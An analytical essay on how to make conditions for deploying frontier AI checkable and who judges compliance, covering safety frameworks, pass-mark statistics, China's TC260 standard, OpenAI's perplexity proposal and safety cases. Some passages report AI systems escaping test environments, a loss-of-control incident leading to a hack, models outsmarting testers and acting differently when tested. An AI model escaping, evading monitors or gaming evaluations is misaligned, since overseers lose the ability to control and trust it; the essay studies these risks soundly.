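# Conditions for Deploying Advanced AI: How to Make Them Checkable, and Who Judges Compliance

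## What a deployment condition contains and who applies one today

A deployment condition is a requirement that a developer must show it has met before releasing an AI system or putting it to a stated use. Most conditions now in force concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, and a few severe harms: help with biological or chemical weapons, large cyberattacks, and AI research that runs largely without people. Developers write most of these conditions themselves, in published policies called safety frameworks. Twelve companies had one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities.

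Governments began applying deployment conditions later, and have done so unevenly. In June 2026, an order from the US Department of Commerce led Anthropic, a leading AI developer, to switch off its two newest models for every customer. The department lifted the order eighteen days later.

### The eight parts of a condition

A company could in good faith publish the condition "the model may be released once adequate safeguards are in place", but two careful people could apply it to the same test results and reach opposite verdicts without either of them violating it. A condition that people can check has eight parts, and this one either omits each part or leaves it vague.

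- The use covered: who may use the model, through what channel and for what purpose. Lending a model to fifty security firms is a very different act from publishing its weights, the numerical parameters that anyone could then copy and run.
- The trigger: the event or finding that brings the condition into force. Usually this is a capability threshold, a stated level of dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards become compulsory.
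- The thing measured: the property that the judge looks at. "Safeguards" might mean how often the model refuses dangerous requests, or how many hours an expert needs to get round the refusals, or how hard the weights are to steal.
- The pass mark: the test result, fixed in advance, that separates meeting the condition from failing it. In the sample clause the word "adequate" stands where the pass mark should be.
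- The evidence accepted: what counts as proof, and from whom. A developer might offer its own test results, an outside laboratory's results, or a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use).
- The judge of compliance: the person or body whose verdict decides whether the developer has met the condition. Where a text names nobody, the developer judges itself.
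- The default outcome: what happens when the evidence is inconclusive, or when a deadline passes without a verdict. Either the model goes out or it waits, and for dangers that are hard to test this may settle more cases than the pass mark does.
- The amendment rule: who may change the condition, when, and on what grounds. Without one, a developer that expects to fail can redefine "adequate" the week before launch.

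Existing frameworks specify some of these parts and omit others. The March 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes an older rule from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, under which OpenAI could deploy only models that scored "medium" or below once safeguards were in place. OpenAI did the scoring on its own scale, but the rule had a pass mark of sorts. The December edition quotes the replacement, under which OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. The trigger is fairly definite. For biology and chemistry, it is meaningful help to a novice in making a known weapon, compared with what the novice could have done with the tools of 2021. The pass mark is less definite, because the rule now requires risks to be "sufficiently minimized" instead of setting a maximum score.

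What to measure is also unsettled. Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the developers' industry body, compares four candidates. The computing power used in training is easy to count but a rough guide to danger, since better algorithms can produce dangerous abilities with less of it. An estimate of risk, meaning the likelihood of a given amount of harm, would be the most direct measure. Aviation regulators set such limits, for example on the probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour, but they have accident data and well-understood failure modes, and AI developers have little of either. Capability thresholds, which most frameworks use, fall between these two. Meta starts from outcomes. It lists catastrophes it regards as intolerable and asks whether a model would uniquely enable someone to cause one. The brief ends with several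 open questions, including how to determine that a model has crossed a threshold. This is a large gap, because a condition can't take effect if nobody can tell that its threshold has been crossed.

### Testing, auditing and deciding

Testing a model means measuring what it can do, or how well its safeguards hold when someone tries to defeat them. Auditing a company means comparing its conduct with its own policy or with the law, such as whether staff ran the tests they promised and whether the weights are as secure as the company has publicly described. Deciding on release means weighing such findings and saying yes or no. People often call all three "evaluation", which obscures how little the result of one settles about the others. A tester may establish that a model finds software flaws as well as a professional without having a view on whether the company should sell it. Similarly, an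 auditor may confirm that a company fully followed a framework that is itself lax.

American federal policy currently provides for testing AI models without a power to decide whether they are released. Under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, the director of the National Security Agency determines which models count as "covered frontier models", with the help of classified tests of hacking ability (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). Developers may then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they give it to other trusted partners. The order rules out reading this scheme as authority for compulsory licensing or clearance before release, so the developer still decides whether to release a model after a bad test result.

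Illinois will require large developers to undergo annual independent compliance audits from 2028, according to Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's survey of the new American rules. California officials have proposed going further and dividing the work among different bodies. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* describes their report of November 16, 2026. Licensed verification organisations would turn state standards into tests, assess developers continuously, and give the state their unredacted findings. State officials could order a halt on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control. By default, the model would stay off while courts reviewed the order, unless a judge suspended the order. The proposal would not be binding until the legislature acted.

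The split matters because a body that can do one of these jobs well may be unfit for another. Testers need technical skill and deep access to the model. Whoever decides on release needs authority and must answer for both the harm a release might do and the benefits lost by refusing it.

### Public release and internal use

Deployment includes internal deployment, in which a company puts a model to work on its own code and research, sometimes before any customer sees it. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), which introduced the idea of a safety framework, already treated this as deployment in the full sense. METR wrote that if a developer could not stop users from getting a model's help with biological weapons, it would have to withhold the model from its own staff too. OpenAI's framework has a similar rule for models that reach a "Critical" threshold, its top tier. The company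 must have safeguards in place while developing such a model, whatever its plans for release.

Conditions reach this far because several of the dangers can arise without a launch, so a condition that applied only on launch day would come too late. A thief can steal the weights of a model that no outsider has ever used. Automated AI research, one of the three threats that METR finds most often in the frameworks, would happen mainly inside the developer. These dangers became less hypothetical in 2026. Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* reports that models had begun to outsmart the people stress-testing them, and that a loss-of-control incident at OpenAI led to a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

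By December 2025, nine of the twelve frameworks METR counted had conditions for halting deployment, and eight had conditions for halting development.

### From METR's proposal to the Seoul commitments

METR, then called ARC Evals, published its proposal on September 26, 2023. It had been consulting with several parties on the idea, and Anthropic (2023) had put the first version of its own Responsible Scaling Policy into effect a week earlier. Under the proposal, a developer would state what level of dangerous capability it could handle with its current protections, test for that level, and stop if a model exceeded it before the protections improved. METR hoped that people who disagreed about the danger could agree on this. Those who thought AI extremely dangerous would get a halt if the warning signs appeared, and those who thought the worry premature would lose nothing if the signs did not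 appear. METR said this works only if the tests are accurate, and it gave no assurance that they would be.

METR said a good policy would cover limits, protections, evaluation, response and accountability. Under accountability, it asked that outsiders be able to verify compliance and that nobody change the policy in a rushed or opaque way, an early form of amendment rule. It did not name an outside judge. It also advised developers to include an exception. If a company believed its rivals' progress posed an unacceptable risk and had exhausted other remedies, it might in some scenarios continue scaling, provided it told its employees, its board and the authorities that its scaling was no longer safe. METR expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and meant them as practice for regulation.

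Eight months later, on May 21, 2024, sixteen companies turned the idea into an international pledge by agreeing to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The UK government's announcement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), lists Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates among them. Four more companies joined later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework that set thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable unless the company reduced them. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguard could keep its risks below the thresholds.

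AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) preserves the full wording, which fills in more of the eight parts than the headlines did. The developer is the judge, since companies go ahead only if "they assess" that the remaining risk stays below the threshold. The amendment rule is loose, since a company may change its approach as long as it publicly explains why. Each company chooses its own pass mark, with input from its home government "as appropriate". The last line of the definitions adds that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", but does not specify who should be able to do so. Signing also does not guarantee a matching framework. Cohere signed in Seoul, but METR's December 2025 count lists no condition for halting deployment in Cohere's published framework.

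### Who can stop a release in late 2026

No single federal law governs the development or deployment of AI in the United States, as Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) notes, so the power to stop a release is scattered. Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a brief written for Congress, gives the fullest record of that power being used.

| Who | Can they stop a release? | Basis |
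|---|---|---|
| Developer | Yes, at any point | Voluntary: its own safety framework and the Seoul commitments. California's SB 53 obliges large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. |
| Court | Only in a case that someone brings | General powers to grant injunctions. The 2026 rulings that Harris and Cho describe concerned government measures against Anthropic, not a release. |
| State regulator | Not by emergency order in California | State law. The power to order an immediate halt is still a proposal there, as UA.News reports. |
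| European Commission | Yes, for general-purpose models in the EU | Binding law: Article 93 of the EU's AI Act covers restriction, withdrawal and recall. |
| US federal government | In part: it has no general licensing power but has cut off access for foreign nationals | Export control authorities. The testing scheme under Executive Order 14409 and the White House Accord of September 2026 are voluntary. |

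The last row needs explaining because the government stopped two models ten days after the order of June 2 disclaimed any licensing power. The models were Fable 5, which Anthropic had just released to the public, and Mythos 5, which it had given to a small group of cyberdefenders. The Commerce Department's directive barred access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the ban included the company's own foreign employees, so it also affected internal use. To comply, Anthropic disabled both models for everyone. By the company's account, the letter gave no specifics of the security concern, but Anthropic understood it to be a way of bypassing the safeguards. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, called the directive the first known American use of export control authorities of this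 kind. Fortune (2026) reported that when the department lifted the controls on June 30, the Commerce Secretary said officials had spent the two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

Informal control has grown since. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report from July, cites two people familiar with the matter who said that the administration was choosing which companies could use the latest models, a choice that Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. A White House official told CNBC that the administration does not approve releases. In October, Conner (2026) called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* and noted that the government had still not published its framework.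 The same month, Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, told The Information, in *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate*, that the government would use export controls and other executive tools against companies that did not cooperate. Like "adequate", "cooperate" does not specify what a company must do to comply. The Cato Institute objects to this lack of a standard because the government has set itself no threshold to meet before it acts and need not publish its reasons.

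Disputes over these arrangements involve two questions. The first is whether a condition should fix a number before testing begins or ask for a reasoned judgement on all the evidence. xAI and Magic rely heavily on quantitative benchmarks, while Microsoft prefers qualitative thresholds because they are more flexible while the science is young. The second is whether the developer, independent assessors or a public authority should decide if the condition has been met. Answering one question does not settle the other. OpenAI's old rule set a fixed grade but left the decision to someone inside the company, and the directive of June 2026 gave the decision to a public body but used a standard that the government did not publish.

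## Fixing numerical pass marks before testing

Setting a numerical pass mark before testing leaves little to argue about afterwards. Suppose a developer promises to release a model only if testers get dangerous instructions out of it in no more than 3 of 1,000 attempts. If they succeed 9 times, the developer can't release the model without openly breaking its promise. If it had promised only "adequate" safeguards, it could have called the same result adequate, and might have sincerely believed that with a launch date set and customers waiting.

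The legal scholar Louis Kaplow analysed the economics of this choice in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). A rule settles what the law requires before people act, while a standard leaves some of that for a judge to decide afterwards. A limit of 55 miles per hour is a rule, and a ban on driving at an "excessive" speed is a standard. A rule takes more work to write, because somebody must first determine that 55 is the right figure. It takes less work to apply, because a driver can read a sign and a court needs only a speed reading. A standard spares the legislature that research, but drivers, lawyers and judges must then repeat parts of it in every case. Kaplow concluded that rules tend to be worth the extra work where the same question comes up often, and that standards tend to be better where cases are rare or unlike one another.

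By that test, rules suit frontier AI better than the number of major releases suggests. A handful of companies each release only a few major models a year, but each developer also has to apply its release condition to interim versions, changes in the safeguards and each new group of users. It also has to predict the verdict months ahead, when it decides how much to spend on protection, and a published number makes that prediction easier. A published number also limits a public judge's discretion. When the US Commerce Department cut off access to Anthropic's models in June 2026, Anthropic had no published figure to check the decision against.

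Holden Karnofsky made a related argument about AI in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), written at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. (Karnofsky is married to the president of Anthropic.) Under an if-then commitment, if a model gains ability X, the developer must delay release or further development until protections Y are in place. In his running example, X is the ability to walk a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, and Y is safeguards that keep ordinary users from getting such help. Like METR a year earlier, Karnofsky expected that people who disagree about the danger could still agree on such a commitment. Agreeing early also gives developers more time to prepare. The Frontier Model Forum notes that protections against biological, chemical and cyber risks may take considerable resources and lead time, so a developer that waits for a bad result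 before choosing them may be unable to build them soon enough.

X, the capability that triggers safeguards in Karnofsky's if-then commitments, need not be defined by a number, and many existing commitments describe it in words. A number makes it harder to dispute whether a model has reached X. But rule-writers have to choose the right number in advance, and this work, which Kaplow assigned to them, is hard without accident records like those in aviation.

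### What the number can be a number of

Most proposals base the pass mark on computing power, capability or risk. Writers define these differently, and *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) gives some of the clearest definitions.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. A compute threshold like this works better for choosing which models to examine than for clearing them. The Frontier Model Forum points out that such a threshold can miss a small model with dangerous abilities and overload evaluators with large models that have only harmless ones.

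The survey uses "capability threshold" to mean a combination of what a model can do and the protections that would be adequate for it. A numerical version might require stronger safeguards once a fifth of novices can complete a certain laboratory task with the model's help. The survey distinguishes this from a red line, which is an ability so unacceptable that no safeguard makes up for it. The difference matters to whoever writes the condition because a developer can get past a capability threshold, but not a red line, by spending money on protection.

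A risk threshold limits the probability and severity of harm, for example to one chance in 100,000 a year of an accident that kills a thousand people. No test of a model measures that probability directly, so somebody has to estimate it from test results and guesses about who would misuse the model and how competently.

Schuett and colleagues at the OECD, Oxford and the Centre for the Governance of AI asked experts about 98 statements on thresholds in September and October 2024. They invited 379 people, and 166 took part, though not all finished. The experts broadly agreed that there should be several types of threshold with different purposes, and that neither companies nor governments should set them alone. They also agreed that compute alone should not determine whether a risk is unacceptable. They disagreed about what else compute thresholds should do, how to justify any particular threshold,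 and how many tiers to have. Some doubted that thresholds suit advanced AI at all, because the methods for measuring it are so poor.

The survey supports numerical thresholds less than its title might suggest. The researchers asked about eight qualities a threshold might have, and their summary lists five as points of general agreement: thresholds should be verifiable by outsiders, enforceable by governments, future-proof, justified and designed to account for uncertainty. Being quantitative was one of the eight, but it is not on that list. The researchers also warn that they never asked directly whether thresholds were appropriate, and that the questionnaire may have implied that they were. So the experts' agreement mostly concerns whether outsiders can check a threshold. Setting a number is one way to make that possible, but only if the test behind it is large enough to support the claim.

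### How many trials a number needs

Suppose the condition concerns how often a safeguard fails. Let p be the true failure rate, the share of attempts of some kind that would get past the safeguard. Testers can't observe p. They run n trials and count failures. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failure at all is (1 − p)^n. To claim something with 95% confidence, they look for the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

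(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true failure rate were above 3/n, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials would be less than 1 in 20. One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, as the last column shows.

| Trials | Upper bound on the failure rate after no failures | After one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 4.7% |
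| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.47% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.047% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.016% |

A thousand trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably no higher than 0.3%. At that rate, if users make a million such attempts, up to 3,000 could succeed. Showing a rate of at most one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, or roughly 47,000 in all if one fails. Automated tests can run that many trials, but tests in which an expert spends a day trying to break the safeguards can't, nor can trials in which novices attempt real laboratory work. Pass marks for those will have to be much coarser or rest partly on other evidence.

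The arithmetic also assumes that trials are independent, so that once the failure rate is known, the result of one trial doesn't help predict the next. Test sets often violate this. For example, a set of 1,000 prompts might consist of 50 basic questions, each worded 20 ways. A model that refuses one wording tends to refuse the others, so the later wordings add little information. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each cluster and ρ is the correlation within it. With m = 20 and ρ = 0.5, the divisor is 10.5, so the 1,000 prompts count as about 95 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 0.3% to about 3%. If the wordings were perfectly correlated, the prompts would count as only 50 trials, and the bound would be 6%.

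Even if the trials are perfectly independent, their results apply only to the kind of attempt that the testers sampled. A malicious user searches for a prompt that works rather than drawing prompts at random, and can then reuse and share it. Changing the model or its safeguards after the test also weakens the result, since p may have changed. There is growing evidence that models behave differently when they can tell they are being tested. A numerical condition therefore has to specify the pass mark, the version of the model, the source of the prompts and the effort that attackers may put in.

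### Fixing the number of attempts

A developer that fails a test will usually want to try again, often for good reasons, such as having repaired the fault. But repeated attempts make a pass weaker evidence of safety. If an unsafe system has a 5% chance of passing each attempt by luck, its chance of passing at least once in k attempts is 1 − 0.95^k, which is about 40% for ten attempts and more than half for fourteen. A developer that reported only its last result would be telling the truth about that test, but readers who took the risk of error to be 5% would badly underestimate it.

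A condition with a pass mark should also fix the number of attempts. The permitted error can then be divided among them. If a developer may have ten tries and the overall chance of a false pass is to stay near 5%, each try can have only about a 0.5% chance of a false pass. The 3 in the rule of three then rises to about 5.3, so a developer that wants to show a failure rate of at most 0.3% needs nearly 1,800 clean trials instead of 1,000.

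This calculation also assumes that attempts are independent. An unchanged model will probably fail again on the same questions, so retries are less dangerous than the formula implies. But if the developer trains the model on the questions it failed, the chance of a false pass can rise far above 40% without the model becoming any safer on questions it hasn't seen. Using new questions for each attempt would limit this. The condition also has to define an attempt, because a company that privately runs the test nine times and submits the tenth result has made ten attempts, even if it reports only one. Counting attempts accurately requires a log of every run, started before the first one.

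### China's 90% rule

China already uses numerical pass marks for AI on a large scale. TC260, its national cybersecurity standards committee, issued *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), numbered TC260-003, to support the filing that providers must make with the authorities. It applies to services offered to the public in mainland China, so it doesn't cover a company's internal deployment. The document lists 31 risks, including inciting subversion of the state, discrimination, leaks of trade secrets and unreliable medical information. Providers build their own banks of test questions, test their services on random samples of those questions and compare the results with fixed pass marks.

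| What the provider checks | Smallest question bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers free of all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should not refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at most 5% |

The document requires the sample sizes and pass marks but only recommends the bank sizes, except for the 500 questions that the model should refuse. Providers must run the first check three ways, using human reviewers, keyword lists and classification models. Training data has separate pass marks. For example, reviewers inspecting at least 4,000 randomly chosen items must find at least 96% acceptable.

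Parts of this design are good. The limit on refusals stops a provider from passing with a model that turns down every awkward question. Providers must also keep their questions up to date, which makes it harder to train a model to memorise the answers, though this requirement does not cover questions that the model should not refuse. The document recommends monthly updates, but a provider that makes them less often can still pass. The rules also cover many broadly similar services, which is the situation in which Kaplow expected a rule to be worth the effort of writing.

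The 90% figure is the share of sampled answers that contain none of the listed risks. The questions are meant to provoke bad answers, so a 10% failure rate on them doesn't mean a tenth of ordinary conversations go wrong. The mark's strictness depends on how hard the provider's chosen questions are. Averaging also hides failures concentrated in one risk. The document recommends a minimum of only 50 questions on promoting terrorism or extremism. That is 2.5% of a bank of 2,000, so a model could answer all of them badly and still have most of its error allowance left. The refusal check would probably miss this too, since the recommended minimum on that risk is only 20 questions in a bank of 500, or 4%, and the model may answer 5% of the questions it should refuse.

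The text also doesn't limit how many samples a provider may draw. A service whose answers are acceptable 89% of the time ought to fail, but it would pass a single check on 1,000 fresh questions by luck about 17% of the time. With ten such attempts, it would pass at least once about 84% of the time. This may be tolerable for content that offends the censor, but a mark that allows 100 bad answers in 1,000 would be useless for preventing help with a pathogen, where one bad answer could be enough to do harm.

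TC260 also tells providers to pay attention to long-term risks, to be cautious about AI that may deceive humans or replicate itself, and to watch for uses in malware and in biological or chemical weapons. Frontier safety frameworks concentrate on these dangers, but the document gives no question bank or pass mark for any of them. Its numerical requirements cover the harms that are easiest to count, which may also be the ones the Chinese authorities care about most.

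The verdict still involves judgement, even with fixed pass marks. A provider may assess itself or hire a third party. If it assesses itself, three responsible people must sign the report, including the provider's legal representative, who may sign in two capacities. A provider that misses a requirement explains why, and it can offer proof that another measure achieves the same effect. The report then concludes overall that the service "partially" meets the requirements, and the document doesn't specify whether the authorities must refuse such a service.

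The rules became a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, on November 1, 2025. *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025) keeps the 90% rate as a requirement but moves the sizes of the question banks to an appendix marked "for reference". It also drops the chapter containing the warning about deception and self-replication. Companies subject to the standard, including Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and DeepSeek, helped draft it. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University that translated both documents, doubts how far the authorities can enforce the stricter measures, because competition is fierce and Chinese companies replace their models quickly.

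### OpenAI's proposal for limits based on perplexity

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on November 22, 2026, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using a different kind of number. He suggested that developers agree on common limits based partly on perplexity, and stop at each one until they meet a stated safety milestone. Eight days later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, took up the idea in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*.

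Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A language model works through a text one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one) and gives a probability to every token that might come next. Testers take a text that the model has not trained on, note the probability p_i that it gave to each token that did come next, and average over all N tokens:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln p_i

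Researchers also call this quantity the cross-entropy loss, and lower is better. Raising e to the power of this loss gives the perplexity. A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

Pachocki published OpenAI's results on a sample of its own code. GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99, and GPT-4 about 0.91. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, those are perplexities of roughly 2.7 and 2.5. Below 0.8, OpenAI saw what Pachocki calls transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics, and a model at about 0.76 began solving open mathematical problems that his colleagues had long thought about. He expects further jumps between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) points out that this range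 is an extrapolation, not the ceiling he wants the industry to adopt.

He argues that perplexity outlasts other tests. The benchmarks that researchers used for GPT-2 and GPT-3 were largely exhausted by GPT-4, and today's benchmarks would have revealed almost nothing about GPT-2, but perplexity has remained usable throughout. Using it also doesn't require guessing which dangerous ability will appear next, whereas a capability test covers only dangers that somebody has thought of. It is a better measure than compute because it reflects better algorithms as well as bigger computers. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus made this point in a personal capacity, as quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

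Pachocki himself lists four difficulties. Developers use different test sets and training data, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about. It doesn't measure progress made after pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. And no one knows its floor, which is set by how much of any text is inherently unpredictable. As models approach that floor, smaller improvements in the score will correspond to larger gains in ability, so limits would have to be set more finely just as measurement errors began to matter more.

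The omission of later training is the most damaging of these for a release condition. Reasoning step by step before answering can let a model do far more, but it leaves the model's perplexity unchanged. Thezvi observes that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although GPT-5.2 came almost three years later and is much more capable. A limit set just below GPT-4's score could have allowed nearly all of that progress. This is presumably why both OpenAI texts call for other measurements alongside perplexity, though neither specifies which ones or how much weight to give them.

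Comparison between companies may be easier to fix. Scores are hard to compare partly because developers split text into tokens differently, and a model that predicts longer tokens makes fewer but harder predictions. Microsoft splits text the same way as OpenAI and got permission to use OpenAI's test set, on which the MAI-2 Base model scored 0.819. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, suggested that other companies might report bits per byte, which divides the total loss by the length of the text instead of by the number of tokens. They would still need a shared test set. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's scores because they come from its internal code, according to a TechCrunch report relayed by Infocom.

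Developers have spent years trying to lower perplexity, but an agreed limit would give a company close to it a reason to keep its official score high. The company could, for example, train on less code of the kind in the test set and put the effort into other subjects. An outside body with several secret test sets could make this harder, but nobody has proposed one in detail.

OpenAI's plan is still far from a checkable condition. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki named no first limit and no date. The November 30 post adds no figure, judge or penalty, and Infocom observes that it leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what part governments would play. The plan is clearer about the default outcome, which is that developers would wait at the limit until they had shown sufficient safeguards. The rule for amending the limits is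 loose. They could rise as confidence in safety techniques increases and as human capabilities grow, but the post doesn't specify whose confidence counts. In a post quoted by NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" and added that the details would matter a lot.

Perplexity would serve only as the trigger. To go beyond the first limit, a developer would have to show that it can monitor its model well enough. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to the tools that now scan a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Neither text gives a number for how good the monitoring must be. OpenAI accepts that interpreting the standards will "inevitably require some degree of judgment", and under this plan most of that judgement would be about whether the monitoring was good enough.

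## Judging a structured safety argument case by case

OpenAI's perplexity plan would still leave somebody to decide whether a developer can monitor its model well enough. One reason to rely on judgement is that risk depends on the model, its safeguards and its use together, while a test score usually describes only one of them. If a filter blocks 99.9% of dangerous requests, that figure is informative when the company runs the model on its own computers but worthless when it publishes the weights, because users can then run the model without the filter. A model too weak to help anyone build a weapon might miss a pass mark for refusals without putting anybody in danger. Rule-writers could set a separate pass mark for each combination, but five kinds of use, four levels of ability and three sets of safeguards would already require 60. With so few cases of each kind, Kaplow's reasoning favours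 a standard.

A number written today may also measure the wrong thing in a year. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance and began requiring a case that its models were far enough from its capability thresholds. According to the change log of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), predefined tests may miss new risks or be too cautious, and the company's most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve them in advance. A perplexity limit would have become outdated in a similar way, because it doesn't capture progress made after pretraining.

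Fixed rules also invite gaming, and thezvi argues in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* that no reasonable set of rules can withstand people determined to game it. He was commenting on the resignation of David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports and, when he left, called for looking beyond specific rules and new laws to the companies' culture. This supports case-by-case judgement less than it first appears to, because thezvi wants rules, laws and a better culture together, and a company with a bad culture can write a misleading argument as easily as it can train a model to pass a test.

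### The parts of a safety case

A judgement needs some structure for others to be able to check it, and the usual structure is a safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, note that safety-critical industries such as aviation and nuclear power have historically used safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that AI developers should likewise be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. "Safe enough" here means that the system doesn't pose unacceptable risk, so a safety case can admit some danger as long as it argues that the danger is tolerable.

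An author builds the argument from the top down, and a reviewer then tries to break it:

1. The top claim names the system, the use, the harm and how much of that harm is tolerable. Nobody can judge "the model is safe", because it leaves out all but the first.
2. Sub-claims divide the top claim into statements that people can check separately. The author must also explain why the top claim follows if they are all true.
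3. Evidence supports each of the lowest sub-claims. It may be a test result, a security audit, a record of past use or published research.
4. Doubts, which safety engineers call defeaters, are reasons why a step might fail. One doubt may contradict a claim outright, as when a tester does get dangerous help from the model. Another may discredit the evidence, for example because the test questions had leaked into the training data. A third may accept the evidence but deny that it supports the claim, because the testers wrote only in English and users will write in every language. The author answers each doubt or records it as a remaining risk.
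5. The reviewer looks for doubts that the author missed, decides whether the answers hold up, and judges whether the remaining risk is tolerable. The verdict can be yes, no, or yes for a narrower use.

Small doubts can add up to a large one. If the top claim needs n sub-claims and the reviewer's doubt about the i-th is d_i, then

P(all sub-claims true) ≥ 1 − (d_1 + d_2 + … + d_n).

A reviewer who is 95% sure of each of ten sub-claims may be as little as 50% sure that all ten are true. If the doubts are independent, the figure is 0.95^10, or about 60%. Either figure would be a poor basis for a claim about catastrophe.

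Safeguards that back one another up strengthen a safety argument only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose a filter misses 10% of dangerous requests, and a second monitor also misses 10%. Together they miss only 1% if their failures are unrelated, but they may miss the full 10% if the same disguise fools both. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes four layers of protection, intended to reduce dependence on any single safeguard. A reviewer should ask for tests of the layers together, since separate tests can't show how much their failures overlap.

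### An example: novices and biological weapons

A safety argument might claim that a model gives novices no significant help with a biological weapon. Anthropic's policy contains a more exact version, which covers models able to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic recommends that any developer of such a model make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm by using the developer's products or stealing the model's weights.

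A developer can support the claim by arguing either that the model cannot give the help, or that it can but its safeguards prevent it from doing so. In an early post on safety cases, Anthropic called the first argument probably the cleanest one that the models of the day would not cause a catastrophe, but expected to need others as models improved. The second argument also requires the model's weights to be secure, because a thief can run a stolen model without the safeguards.

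| Sub-claim | Possible evidence | Where a reviewer would press |
|---|---|---|
| The developer has considered every realistic way a novice could misuse the model | Threat assessments by biologists and security specialists | Who searched for omissions, and did they consider people who combine the model with other tools? |
| Novices do little better with the model than without it | A controlled trial using harmless substitute tasks | Was the trial large enough, and do the tasks resemble the dangerous ones? |
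| Testers saw the model's full ability | Expert tests of a version that doesn't refuse | Did they give it the tools and time that a real user would? Could it tell that it was in a test? |
| If the model could help, the safeguards would stop it | Skilled testers' attempts to get round them | How long did they try, and through which products? |
| Outsiders can't readily steal the weights | A security audit | Did the audit cover contractors and outside software? |

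Suppose that in the trial, 40 novices attempt the substitute tasks with the model and 40 without it. Six succeed with the model and four without. The developer correctly reports that the difference isn't statistically significant. But the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly −9 to +19 percentage points, so the trial is too small to rule out that the model raises the novices' success rate from 10% to 29%. Narrowing the interval to five points either side of the estimate would take about 330 people in each group. The lack of a statistically significant difference is therefore poor evidence that the model gives no help that matters for safety. The reviewer should ask what increase the developer, before running the trial, would have counted as significant for safety.

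Suppose the developer falls back on its safeguards, and the reviewer finds that testers tried to defeat them only in the company's chat app. The top claim also covers outside programmers who connect their own software to the model. The reviewer could approve the app but refuse access for those programmers until the developer had tested the safeguards there too. With a single pass mark for the whole release, the reviewer would have to approve or refuse both together.

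### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and a grader rewards some of the results. A model can do damage at this stage if it gets out of its test environment, as OpenAI's agents did more than once that summer.

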